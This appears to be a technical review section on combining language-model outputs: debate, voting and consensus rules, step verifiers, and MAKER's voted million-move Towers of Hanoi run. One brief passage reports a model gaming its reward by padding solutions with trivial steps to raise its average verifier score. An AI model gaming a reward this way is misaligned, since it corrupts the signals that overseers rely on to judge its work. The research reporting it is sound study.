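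Debate looks better when the agents run on different models, which probably share fewer mistakes. In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a group of five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. A vote with one answer per model averaged 71.7%, and two rounds of decentralized debate averaged 74.2%. But a vote with five answers per model averaged 74.0%, so extra sampling gave nearly the same gain without discussion.

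The paper's own method did best, at 76.3%. It estimates the probability each model assigns to each option and multiplies these probabilities across models. Suppose one model gives option X a probability of 90% and two others give it 45%, with the rest going to Y. A plain vote picks Y by two to one, while multiplication picks X, because the confident model outweighs two that are nearly undecided. Unlike a plain vote, the method needs some labelled questions to turn the models' responses into reliable probabilities. It also assumes that the models' evidence is independent, so shared mistakes make the result overconfident.

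A group of different models doesn't always beat its best member. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), seven agents running on three small models debated 100 MMLU-Pro questions. The group scored 51.0% with its best-performing rule, while Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 51.4%.

### Vote, consensus or judge

Most debate systems end with a majority vote, a consensus or a judge's decision (Tillmann, 2025, *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*). *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules and three consensus rules in groups of three Llama 3 8B agents. Under the consensus rules, agents refined a shared solution until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they developed several solutions and began voting after the third round.

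Consensus did better on three sets of knowledge questions, by an average of 2.8 points. Voting did better on three reasoning tasks, by an average of 13.2 points. Its lead was 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps. These averages leave out approval voting, in which agents may support any number of answers. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents often approved every answer.

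The voting rules also made the agents talk for longer, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 under consensus, so the counting rule may not explain the whole difference. On the murder mysteries, the consensus groups scored 28.4%, about the same as one agent reasoning alone, which suggests they may have settled too early. But in a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds before the vote increased from one to ten. Having every agent draft its own answer before reading the others improved results by up to 3.3%.

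In the master's thesis *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) adds a judge to the comparison and finds that judges, like votes, work better on logic tasks than on knowledge tasks. In the experiments by Bilgin and colleagues, a GPT-5-mini judge raised the score of three agents running on the small model Phi-4 to 67.2% on general exam questions, Phi-4's best result on those questions. The judge was much stronger than the debaters, so part of the gain may come from its own knowledge.

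Bilgin and colleagues applied their voting and consensus rules to the same debates, which removes some of the differences in how the agents talked. Stopping at the first majority worked best on StrategyQA, while requiring unanimity worked best for some five-agent groups on exam questions with four options. With seven agents and up to ten options, the best results usually came from stopping when the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, fell below a threshold. With seven agents and four options, their threshold stops the debate on a four-to-three split but continues it on a split of four, two and one, even though the leading answer is further ahead in the second split.

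Agreement after discussion can also hide a loss of information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts about contested ethical and news questions and checked which facts still appeared in their messages. After three rounds, GPT-4.1 agents no longer mentioned 54% to 73% of the important facts, and Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents no longer mentioned 22% to 38%. An agent may still have used a fact it no longer mentioned, so these figures probably overstate how much information the groups lost.

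Unanimity is much weaker evidence of a correct answer after a debate than among independent voters. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, all five debating agents ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions. Five independent samples from the same model gave the same wrong answer on 2.4%.

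## Step verifiers: voting on whether each step is correct

A step verifier judges whether each step of a solution is correct and leaves the solution unchanged, whereas agents in a debate rewrite their solutions after reading one another's. Voting on steps is difficult in free-form reasoning because two agents seldom take the same steps. Verifiers avoid this problem because they all read the same solution and judge each step as either correct or incorrect. Several verifiers, or several runs of one, can therefore vote on each step of almost any solution.

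### How a verifier scores a step

A process reward model is a step verifier trained to give scores. It reads the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and returns a probability that the current step is correct. In the version that Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) describe in *RelPRM*, the model assigns one number to a positive verdict and another to a negative one. If $z$ is the difference between them, the score is

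$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

so equal numbers give 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Other verifiers write their verdicts in words, with or without reasons. A general language model can do the same job from a prompt, without special training, and researchers then call it a critic.

A verifier can be good at judging one kind of step and poor at another. Gui and colleagues tested VisualPRM, an existing verifier for problems with images, on a solution about a triangle. When they changed $20\cos(60^\circ) = 10$ to $20\cos(60^\circ) = 11$, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.04. But when they mislabeled the side next to the marked angle as the opposite side, the score rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Over 100 questions, VisualPRM scored the correct version of a step above a wrong one 95% of the time for calculations, but only 64% of the time for statements about how things in the picture relate to one another.

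Training a step verifier requires solutions with a label on each step. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgments on steps in solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their verifier picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, while voting on the final answers was right 69.6% of the time. None of the later tests in this section found a lead close to that 8.6-point difference.

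Human labels are expensive, so many researchers let a model produce them. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual method. A model tries several times to finish the solution from each step, and the step is labelled correct if at least one attempt reaches the known right answer. With eight attempts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 attempts. These labels can be wrong in both directions, because a weak model may fail to reach the answer from a correct step and a strong model may recover from an incorrect one. A verifier trained on them learns how likely that model is to reach the right answer from a given point, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct.

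### From step scores to a score for the solution

To compare whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores into one number. The choice of formula can change which solution wins:

| | Step scores | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Solution B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

*Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the average, which gives Solution A the higher score even though its third step is probably wrong. The minimum scores a solution by its worst step. The product gives the chance that every step is right, if the scores are accurate probabilities and errors are independent. It also penalises length. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, while four steps scored at 0.9 each have a product of 0.66.

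A model can easily inflate its average step score by adding trivial steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw this in *ScalePRM* when they trained a model with a reward that depended partly on the share of its steps a verifier marked correct. The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps. One problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 later.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses only the score of the last step. This makes sense if a verifier lowers its score for a step that builds on an earlier error, but not all verifiers do. In the training data of Gui and colleagues, a valid operation can count as correct even when it starts from a wrong premise. A verifier trained on such data could give a high score to the last step of a failed solution.

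### Three uses for the scores

In best-of-$N$ selection, a program samples $N$ solutions and returns the answer from the one with the highest score. It doesn't count votes, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears thirty times.

Score-weighted voting keeps the vote on final answers but gives better-scored solutions more weight. If $w_i$ is the score of solution $i$ and $y_i$ its answer, the result is

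$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = a].$$

Self-consistency is a weighted vote in which every weight is 1. In the earlier example of ten solutions, four end in 18, two end in 26, and 14, 16, 20 and 36 appear once each. Suppose each solution ending in 18 scores 0.4, each ending in 26 scores 0.85, the one ending in 14 scores 0.95, and the rest score 0.2. A plain vote returns 18. A weighted vote returns 26, which has a total score of 1.7 against 1.6 for 18. Best-of-$N$ selection returns 14, which has the highest individual score.

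A program can also use the scores while a model is still writing. In beam search with a width of four, it keeps four partial solutions, samples several next steps for each and keeps the four continuations that score highest. This can remove an error before later steps build on it, whereas the other two uses only choose among finished solutions.

### Sixteen verifications, counted two ways

ScalePRM directly compares voting on whole solutions with voting on steps, but the voters are verifiers and their votes produce training labels. Rahman and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times without seeing the right answer. Each check marked every step correct or incorrect and ended with a verdict on the whole solution.

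For the vote on verdicts, a program finds the majority verdict and randomly picks one of the checks with that verdict. For the vote on steps, it finds the majority judgment on each step and randomly picks a check that matches the majority on every step. The selected check becomes a training example for a new verifier.

Suppose ten of the 16 checks mark only step 3 as wrong, four mark only step 5, and two find no error. The solution fails the verdict vote by 14 to 2, but a check chosen at random from the 14 that found an error has a 29% chance of marking step 5. The step vote marks step 3 as wrong by ten to six and every other step as correct, so the training example always marks step 3 as the error.

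The two votes can also contradict each other, as in the case of the three employees. If three checks each find one error, but in different steps, the solution fails the verdict vote unanimously while every step passes by at least two to one. No check then matches the result of the step vote, so the program has no check to pick. Such cases must have been rare, because each method kept about 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions.

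Rahman and colleagues tested the trained verifiers on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, a verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the test, ignore later errors because it is debatable whether a step that follows correctly from a wrong value is itself correct. Their answer key also comes from a vote. Three people with doctoral-level mathematical training marked each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five agreed.

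The score on this test is an F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. (Elsewhere, F1 usually combines precision and recall.) If $a$ is the accuracy on solutions with an error and $b$ the accuracy on solutions without one, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A verifier that never reports an error gets $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so its F1 is zero even though the ordinary average is 50%. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$, F1 is 0.64. The verifiers in ScalePRM scored as follows, with F1 multiplied by 100:

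| Source of the training labels | Judgments only | Judgments with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Vote on the verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One check, with the right answer supplied | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from voting itself, not from voting on steps. Replacing one check with a vote on verdicts adds 2.7 or 5.2 points, depending on the verifier, while moving the vote from verdicts to steps adds only 0.9 or 0.7. The advantage of step votes is also inconsistent across the four parts of ProcessBench. For the verifier that gives only judgments, step votes lead by 3.7 points on grade-school problems and trail by 2.1 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The reverse is true for the verifier that also writes reasons, where step votes trail on the grade-school problems and lead on OlympiadBench. The comparison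 therefore gives only weak support for voting on steps rather than on verdicts.

The labels from step voting seem better than those from a single check. The researchers labeled 788 steps by hand without seeing the synthetic labels. Step votes matched the hand labels on 89% of the steps, and single checks matched on 76%. Supplying the right answer helped less than voting because, the researchers explain, a verifier that knows the answer tends to pass flawed steps in solutions that reach it and reject sound steps in solutions that don't.

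These votes are used only once, to label training data, and the finished verifier then checks a solution in a single run. A higher F1 doesn't guarantee a more useful verifier. Rahman and colleagues took two of their verifiers, both trained on labels from step votes, and used each separately to reward a 7-billion-parameter model during training. The verifier that writes reasons had the lower F1, but the model trained with it averaged 47.4% on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the model trained with the other.

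They also tried rewarding a model for agreeing with the most common answer among 16 of its own solutions. That worked at first, but after 150 training steps accuracy collapsed because the model had learned to repeat the same wrong answer.

### Do step scores beat a plain vote?

Checking steps can catch solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. However, most comparisons of step checking with self-consistency measure only whether the final answer is right, and their results are mixed.

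The most detailed test here comes from medicine. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, trained a verifier on medical reasoning that physicians had reviewed. On erroneous solutions from their own benchmark, it caught 75.7% of the wrong steps and accepted 95.2% of the correct ones. They then had three models with 8 billion parameters write 64 solutions to each question in two sets of medical exam questions, and used the minimum step score as the score for a solution. Accuracy, in percent, was:

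| Model and question set | Plain vote | Best of 64 | Score-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 75.1 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 62.6 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Meerkat-8B, MedQA | 75.8 | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| Meerkat-8B, MedMCQA | 62.7 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| UltraMedical-8B, MedQA | 78.0 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| UltraMedical-8B, MedMCQA | 66.2 | 65.7 | 66.8 |

Picking the top-scored solution did worse than the plain vote in five of the six cases. Weighting the vote helped in all six, but by only 0.24 to 1.10 points, and only the largest gain was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Perhaps the gains were small because the verifier was trained on errors that researchers had planted in correct reasoning, which may differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

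*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Two of its verifiers did worse than a majority vote when they picked solutions on their own, but better when their scores were used to weight the votes.

A result by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, helps explain this. Suppose a model solves a question with probability $p$. A verifier accepts every right solution but also a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, and a program picks at random among those it accepts. As the number of samples grows, the chance of picking a right solution approaches

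$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, this is 68%, and no number of extra samples can raise it. But if the program takes a vote among the accepted solutions, the right answer gets about 68% of the votes and almost always wins. A vote can thus be right despite many of the verifier's mistakes, while best-of-$N$ selection depends on one solution. Rejecting right solutions does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. If the verifier rejects some right solutions but never accepts a wrong one, best-of-$N$ selection still approaches 100%, only more slowly.

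In practice, verifiers accept many wrong steps. On PRMBench, a test built around planted errors, a widely used verifier from Qwen accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, so a verifier is trained on far more correct steps than wrong ones, even though only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. Training on comparisons between a correct next step and a wrong one lowered the share of wrong steps accepted to 47%.

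Step scores can beat a vote on the final answer when the verifier is good and the problems are hard. Ding and colleagues compared verifiers on the same eight solutions per problem, written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Averaged over four mathematical benchmarks, a plain vote scored 68.7%, and picking the solution that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored highest gave 70.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from OlympiadBench, where the vote scored 43.0% and the verifier 47.6%. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 60.4% of those problems, so a verifier could find many right answers that the vote missed. On grade-school problems, the vote already scored 96.9%, and the verifier scored 96.8%. This verifier was trained on 1.5 million samples, and another trained on 273,000 only matched the vote on average.

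### Rejecting steps that split the verifiers

A program that checks steps during generation can replace a bad step before the solution continues. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. At each step, a model proposes three continuations, and three verifiers score each one from 0 to 1. One verifier checks the step against the image, another checks its logic, and the third checks that it stays relevant to the question. All three run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also writes the solutions, and none receives another's scores. The chosen step becomes part of the solution, much like a committed state, although here the voters judge proposals instead of making them.

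An average can't distinguish scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 from scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. VERDICT tries to reject steps of the second kind. It first moves each verifier's score towards the others. If verifier $i$ first gives a score of $r_i$, its score after the adjustment is

$$a_i = \frac{\lambda_i r_i + m_i}{\lambda_i + 1},$$

where $m_i$ is the average adjusted score of the other two and $\lambda_i$ sets how firmly verifier $i$ holds to its own view. The values are 1.5 for the image verifier, 1.0 for logic and 0.8 for relevance. A program solves the three equations together and accepts the step if the average adjusted score is above 0.6 and the scores lie, on average, less than 0.1 away from it.

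Scores of 0.9 for the image, 0.3 for logic and 0.9 for relevance become about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their average, 0.71, is high enough, but their spread (the average distance from that average) is 0.11, which is too large, so the program rejects the step. A majority vote would have accepted it by two to one. The program picks the accepted candidate with the highest average. If it accepts none, which happens on about 15% of steps, it picks the candidate with the highest average minus spread.

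The paper states that the adjustment leaves the average score unchanged, but its equations preserve only the average weighted by $\lambda_i$. In the example, the plain average rises from 0.700 to 0.708. The method therefore measures disagreement and also gives the image verifier extra influence, and both may contribute to its results. When Sinha and colleagues swapped the $\lambda$ values of the image and relevance verifiers on 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 57.3%. Averaging the scores gave 58.3%.

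The model averaged 66.3% over six benchmarks without verification. With the same verifiers, majority voting on steps raised the average to 67.1%, averaging the verifiers' scores raised it to 68.7%, and VERDICT raised it to 70.2%. Majority voting probably did worse than averaging scores because it treats a score of 0.51 like one of 0.99 when deciding which steps to accept. Five critics trained for this kind of verification all averaged less than the unverified model.

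Self-consistency averaged only 64.6%, also below the unverified model. It lost 5.7 points on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 6.9 on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. A plain vote rarely loses that much, so VERDICT's 5.5-point lead over self-consistency probably overstates its advantage. The 3.8-point gain over the unverified model is a safer estimate. However, the checks make the process take 3.8 times as long when they run one after another.

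The best acceptance rule is also less certain than the averages suggest. On 3DSRBench, lowering the required average from 0.6 to almost zero raised accuracy from 59.0% to 68.7%. This jump is hard to explain, because the change can affect the choice only on steps where no candidate had passed, and those are a small share of the total. Accuracy also rose, to about 60.6%, when the requirement was set too high for any candidate to pass. On the other five benchmarks, 0.6 was the best of the values tested.

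Disagreement is useful only if at least one verifier detects the error. When all three are confidently wrong, VERDICT accepts the step, and Sinha and colleagues do not establish how often this happens. The verifiers and the solver run on the same model, so they may well fail on the same steps.

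## A million puzzle moves with a vote on each

When every step of a task has exactly one right result, a program can count which result the agents propose most often, instead of having a verifier judge steps that a model has already written. Meyerson and colleagues built their system, MAKER, on this kind of vote and ran it on the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The shortest solution with $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so the goal was to get all 1,048,575 moves right.

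### One call, one vote

Each call to the model covers one move, and the prompt gives a strategy in two parts:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise (from the first peg to the second, the second to the third, or the third back to the first).
- If the previous move did move the smallest disk, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.

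An agent that follows this strategy solves the puzzle for any even number of disks without planning ahead. It must return the resulting position as well as the move, so it can make a kind of error that isn't possible in the usual version of the test, where a model lists only the moves.

A program discards any reply that is too long or badly formatted and asks again. Each acceptable reply is one vote for a pair, the move and the resulting position. The program uses first-to-ahead-by-$k$ voting, which ends when one pair leads every other pair by $k$ votes. In step 950,202 of the run, for example, the previous move had taken disk 2 from the third peg to the second, and disk 1, the smallest, was on the first peg. The first part of the strategy applied, so the right answer was to move disk 1 to the second peg. The run used $k = 3$, so such a step is settled if the first three replies match. If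 one of the three gives a different move or position, the score is 2–1 and the program keeps asking. Two more right replies make it 4–1, which ends the vote.

### The chance that a vote is right

Suppose an agent gets a step right with probability $p$, and every wrong reply gives the same wrong result. Take any sequence of votes in which the right result wins. It contains some number $w$ of wrong votes and $w + k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The wrong result wins this sequence, which has probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first probability is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second, whatever $w$ is. Every winning sequence has a losing partner of this kind, so the same ratio holds between the total chances of a right and a wrong decision, and

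$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one is ahead by a fixed amount. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$P_{\text{task}} = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With agents that are right 99.9% of the time, the 20-disk puzzle comes out as follows:

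| Margin $k$ | Chance that one step vote is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | about $10^{-456}$ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The rule also takes extra votes only when the agents disagree. For agents that are right 90% of the time, a margin of three takes 3.7 votes on average and picks the wrong result 0.14% of the time. A majority vote with a fixed seven votes per step is wrong 0.27% of the time, and would need nine votes per step to be more accurate than the margin rule.

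The formula simplifies by assuming that all wrong votes go to one result, which is the worst case for step votes. If the wrong votes split among several results, the right one wins more often than the formula predicts, and can win even when fewer than half of the replies are right. Assuming that all steps are equally difficult is riskier, because one very difficult step can make the whole task fail.

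### Why long tasks need only a slightly larger margin

Setting $P_{\text{task}}$ to at least some target $t$ and solving for $k$ gives

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}} \right\rceil \approx \left\lceil \frac{\ln s - \ln(-\ln t)}{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The number of steps enters only through its logarithm. Adding one to the margin makes a wrong decision less likely by a factor of about $p/(1-p)$, which is 999 when $p = 0.999$, so the task can be roughly a thousand times longer. Thirty disks take more than a billion moves, and a margin of four would be enough for a 95% chance of solving them all.

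The cost follows from how fast the lead grows. Each vote adds one to the right result's lead with probability $p$ and takes one away with probability $1-p$, so the lead grows by $2p-1$ per vote on average. Reaching a lead of $k$ therefore takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes. If one call costs $c$, the whole task costs about

$$\frac{c\,s\,k_{\min}}{2p-1},$$

and since $k_{\min}$ grows with $\ln s$, the cost grows as $s \ln s$. For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, the formulas give:

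| Per-step accuracy | Margin needed | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.2 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.3 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10.5 million |
| 60% | 42 | 220 million |

The cost rises steeply only as accuracy approaches one half, so a cheap model can cost less overall than an expensive one even if it errs ten times as often. Most of the votes on a step can run at the same time, so the waiting time needn't grow as fast as the cost.

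### Voting on longer blocks

Agents could instead propose $m$ moves at a time and vote on the whole block. An agent gets the block right with probability $p^m$. For the wrong rival, Meyerson and colleagues take a block with a mistake in one place, which has probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. The right block is still $p/(1-p)$ times as likely as its rival, so in this model a vote on a block is exactly as reliable as a vote on one move. The trouble is that most samples of a long block match neither candidate. The program has to pay for all of them while it waits for one block to come up often enough to win, and the cost of the whole task becomes

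$$\frac{c\,s\,k_{\min}}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

The cost therefore grows as $p^{-m}$, exponentially in the length of the block. At $p = 0.999$ and with the margin held fixed, blocks of 100 moves cost 1.1 times as much as single moves, blocks of 1,000 cost 2.7 times as much, and blocks of 10,000 about 22,000 times as much. For one vote on the complete sequence, the factor is about $10^{456}$. (A single vote needs a smaller margin than a million votes do, but that takes off less than one power of ten.)

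The formula predicts that some medium-sized blocks reduce the total cost. Blocks of 21 moves require fewer votes, so a margin of two is enough for a 95% chance of success, and the total cost falls by about a third. This saving depends on the assumption that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. A block of 21 moves can go wrong in at least 21 places, and counting a wrong answer for each lowers the chance of success to about 36%. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption favours larger blocks.

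In this puzzle, a vote on the complete sequence is final-answer voting, because the list of moves is the answer. The factor of $10^{456}$ applies only when every step has to match. The difference between step voting and final-answer voting would be much smaller on a mathematics problem with a single number as its answer, because votes can match even when the steps behind them don't.

### The run

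Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got single moves right. They could do this on a random sample of steps, without solving the puzzle first, because the strategy determines the correct position at every step. Adding disks hardly changed a model's error rate. Some small models without a reasoning mode did about as well as more advanced reasoning models.

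Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost for a 95% chance of success, although OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but the researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting the open model, which matters when a run needs millions of calls.

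The run required a winning margin of three votes. The first vote on each step was sampled at temperature 0, which gives the model's most likely reply, and later votes were sampled at temperature 0.1. The system solved the puzzle with no errors. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, so almost all of the cost came from those three rounds. A simpler rule, where the first result to reach three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle without errors.

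This was a single run of more than a million votes. If the steps were all alike, that many correct votes in a row would put the error rate per vote below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. The formula predicts an error rate of one in a billion for agents that are right 99.9% of the time. The run shows that the method can work at this scale, but it has far too few votes to confirm the predicted rate.

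### Discarding suspect replies

MAKER discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or departs from the required format. The rationale is that such a reply often comes from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong, and that asking again takes little compute when each call covers only one move.

To test the length limit, the researchers let replies in the first two rounds run to 2,048 tokens. About one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves where, according to the prompt, there was only one, and it reasoned in circles until it reached the limit. But long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the overall error rate, and the run would have needed a margin of three either way.

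Discarding replies did more to reduce repeated errors on the same step. The researchers counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and evenly spread, a million steps should produce only one or two such cases. There were many more when the program accepted long replies, especially when it also tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. Stricter rules removed some of these cases, which matters more for a vote than a small drop in the average error rate.

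An earlier test was too small to reveal a handful of unusually difficult steps among a million. It ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times, which suggested that repeated errors were not a problem. With an error rate of one in 1,000, independent errors would coincide on an average of only about 0.01 steps in a sample that size.

Besides flagging signs of confusion, the format check removes some replies that are certainly wrong. It requires the new position to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it rejects any reply in which the model lost or duplicated a disk while copying. Some of the benefit probably comes from this knowledge of the puzzle, and a task without such a check might gain less.

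If a share $v$ of the replies passes, the cost of the task is multiplied by $1/v$. Discarding 5% of replies adds about 5% to the cost, while raising the margin from three to four adds a third.

### The step that took 18 votes

A wrong reply passes these checks if it is short and correctly formatted. On step 10,241, the program needed 18 votes to decide, far more than on any other step. The smallest disk had just moved, so the second part of the strategy applied, and the only legal move was disk 2 from the third peg to the second. Two wrong results also received votes. In both samples the paper prints, the model misread the list of disks on the third peg, taking the bottom disk for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. It placed disk 13 at the bottom of the peg in one sample and at the top in the other.

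Under the voting rule, the right result must have finished exactly three votes ahead of the runner-up. If only these three results received votes, the score was 10–7–1, 9–6–3 or 8–5–5. The model was therefore wrong in about half of its replies to this step, compared with about one in 1,000 on a typical step.

Exact matching may have kept the run from failing here. The two wrong results contain the same move and differ only in the position that follows. If the program had compared only the moves, it would have added their votes together, and the right move would never have been three ahead during those 18 votes. The wrong move might have won. A right result that gets half of the replies wins only half the time against a single wrong result that gets the other half, however large the required margin. If two wrong results get a quarter each, the right one wins at least 80% of the time with a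 margin of three.

A check of the puzzle's rules would have rejected both wrong positions, since each has a larger disk on top of a smaller one. MAKER's format check doesn't test for this. This test would be easy to add for the Towers of Hanoi, but many tasks have no rule that a program can check so simply.

Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples after the decision and found that the correct result's margin kept growing. They can't explain why this step was so difficult. They suggest that future systems reword the prompt between votes or use different models, so that one odd input doesn't mislead every voter in the same way. *LEAD* questions whether discarding suspect replies does much against errors that a model makes consistently, and step 10,241 supports that doubt.

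### What the puzzle makes easy

A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, so nobody needs millions of calls to a language model to do it. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose the puzzle because they could add steps at will and check every one. That is a fair defence of the puzzle as a test of reliability. But the puzzle is easy to program because it is so regular, and that regularity also helps step voting.

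They also supplied the strategy, to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. They note that models most often suggest this same strategy when the prompt contains none. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company whose laboratory led the work, also describes the achievement as carrying out a known plan and names planning as a next step. But having the strategy doesn't make the puzzle easy for a model that works alone. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Farajtabar and colleagues (2025) had already supplied one for puzzles of this kind, with little improvement. The strategy was probably necessary for MAKER's success, but it isn't enough to explain it.

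The ready-made steps seem a more serious limitation. Every move in the puzzle is small, has one right result and leads to a position that agents can write in one standard way. Meyerson and colleagues require, informally, that agents be likely to find the right result at each step and that no wrong result be more likely. They call it an open problem to divide tasks well automatically, although they report a first trial in which agents split up multiplication problems themselves. In most practical work, somebody would have to find steps that meet this requirement before the formulas could apply.

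Another objection is that the test is too strict, because many real tasks can succeed despite a few errors. The reply is that requiring zero errors forces researchers to deal with rare failures they might otherwise overlook. For example, the failure at step 10,241 would hardly have shown up in an average accuracy measured over a few thousand steps.

The researchers also argue that narrow steps make agents easier to audit and give them less chance to collude. The run did not test this. All its voters were samples from one model, and none was a deviant agent.

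### How far single models get

Shojaee and colleagues introduced the puzzle as a test for reasoning models in June 2025 and found that accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain number of disks. Cognizant reports that Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 could not solve it beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also puts the limit at roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 when they write the whole solution in one pass.

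Newer models do better, but unevenly. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models increasingly difficult versions of the puzzle and accepted only complete solutions with no illegal moves. All six solved the first two levels. At the fourth level, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded, but the other four failed completely, including GPT-5 Pro, which had done best on the study's logic problems. Stronger models have come out since, so the current limit is probably higher.

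No model in that study could have written out the 20-disk solution in a single response. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, at 1,048,576 tokens. That is one more than the number of moves, and each move takes several tokens to write. Part of MAKER's advantage therefore comes from dividing the work into separate calls. Division alone wouldn't have been enough, because without voting, agents that get 99.9% of single moves right would solve the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time.

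Single models' errors on this puzzle also seem to be mostly random, the kind that voting corrects well. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm in the prompt and asked for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks' labels were shuffled so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as expected if small random errors accumulated, which the paper takes as evidence against a breakdown in reasoning.

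*LEAD* provides similar evidence. It sampled 25 answers from o4-mini for each step of puzzles with up to 12 disks, and at most two of the 25 were wrong at any step. But on Checkers Jumping, another puzzle in the study, the model got some steps wrong more often than right.

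## Checkers Jumping: where step voting stalls

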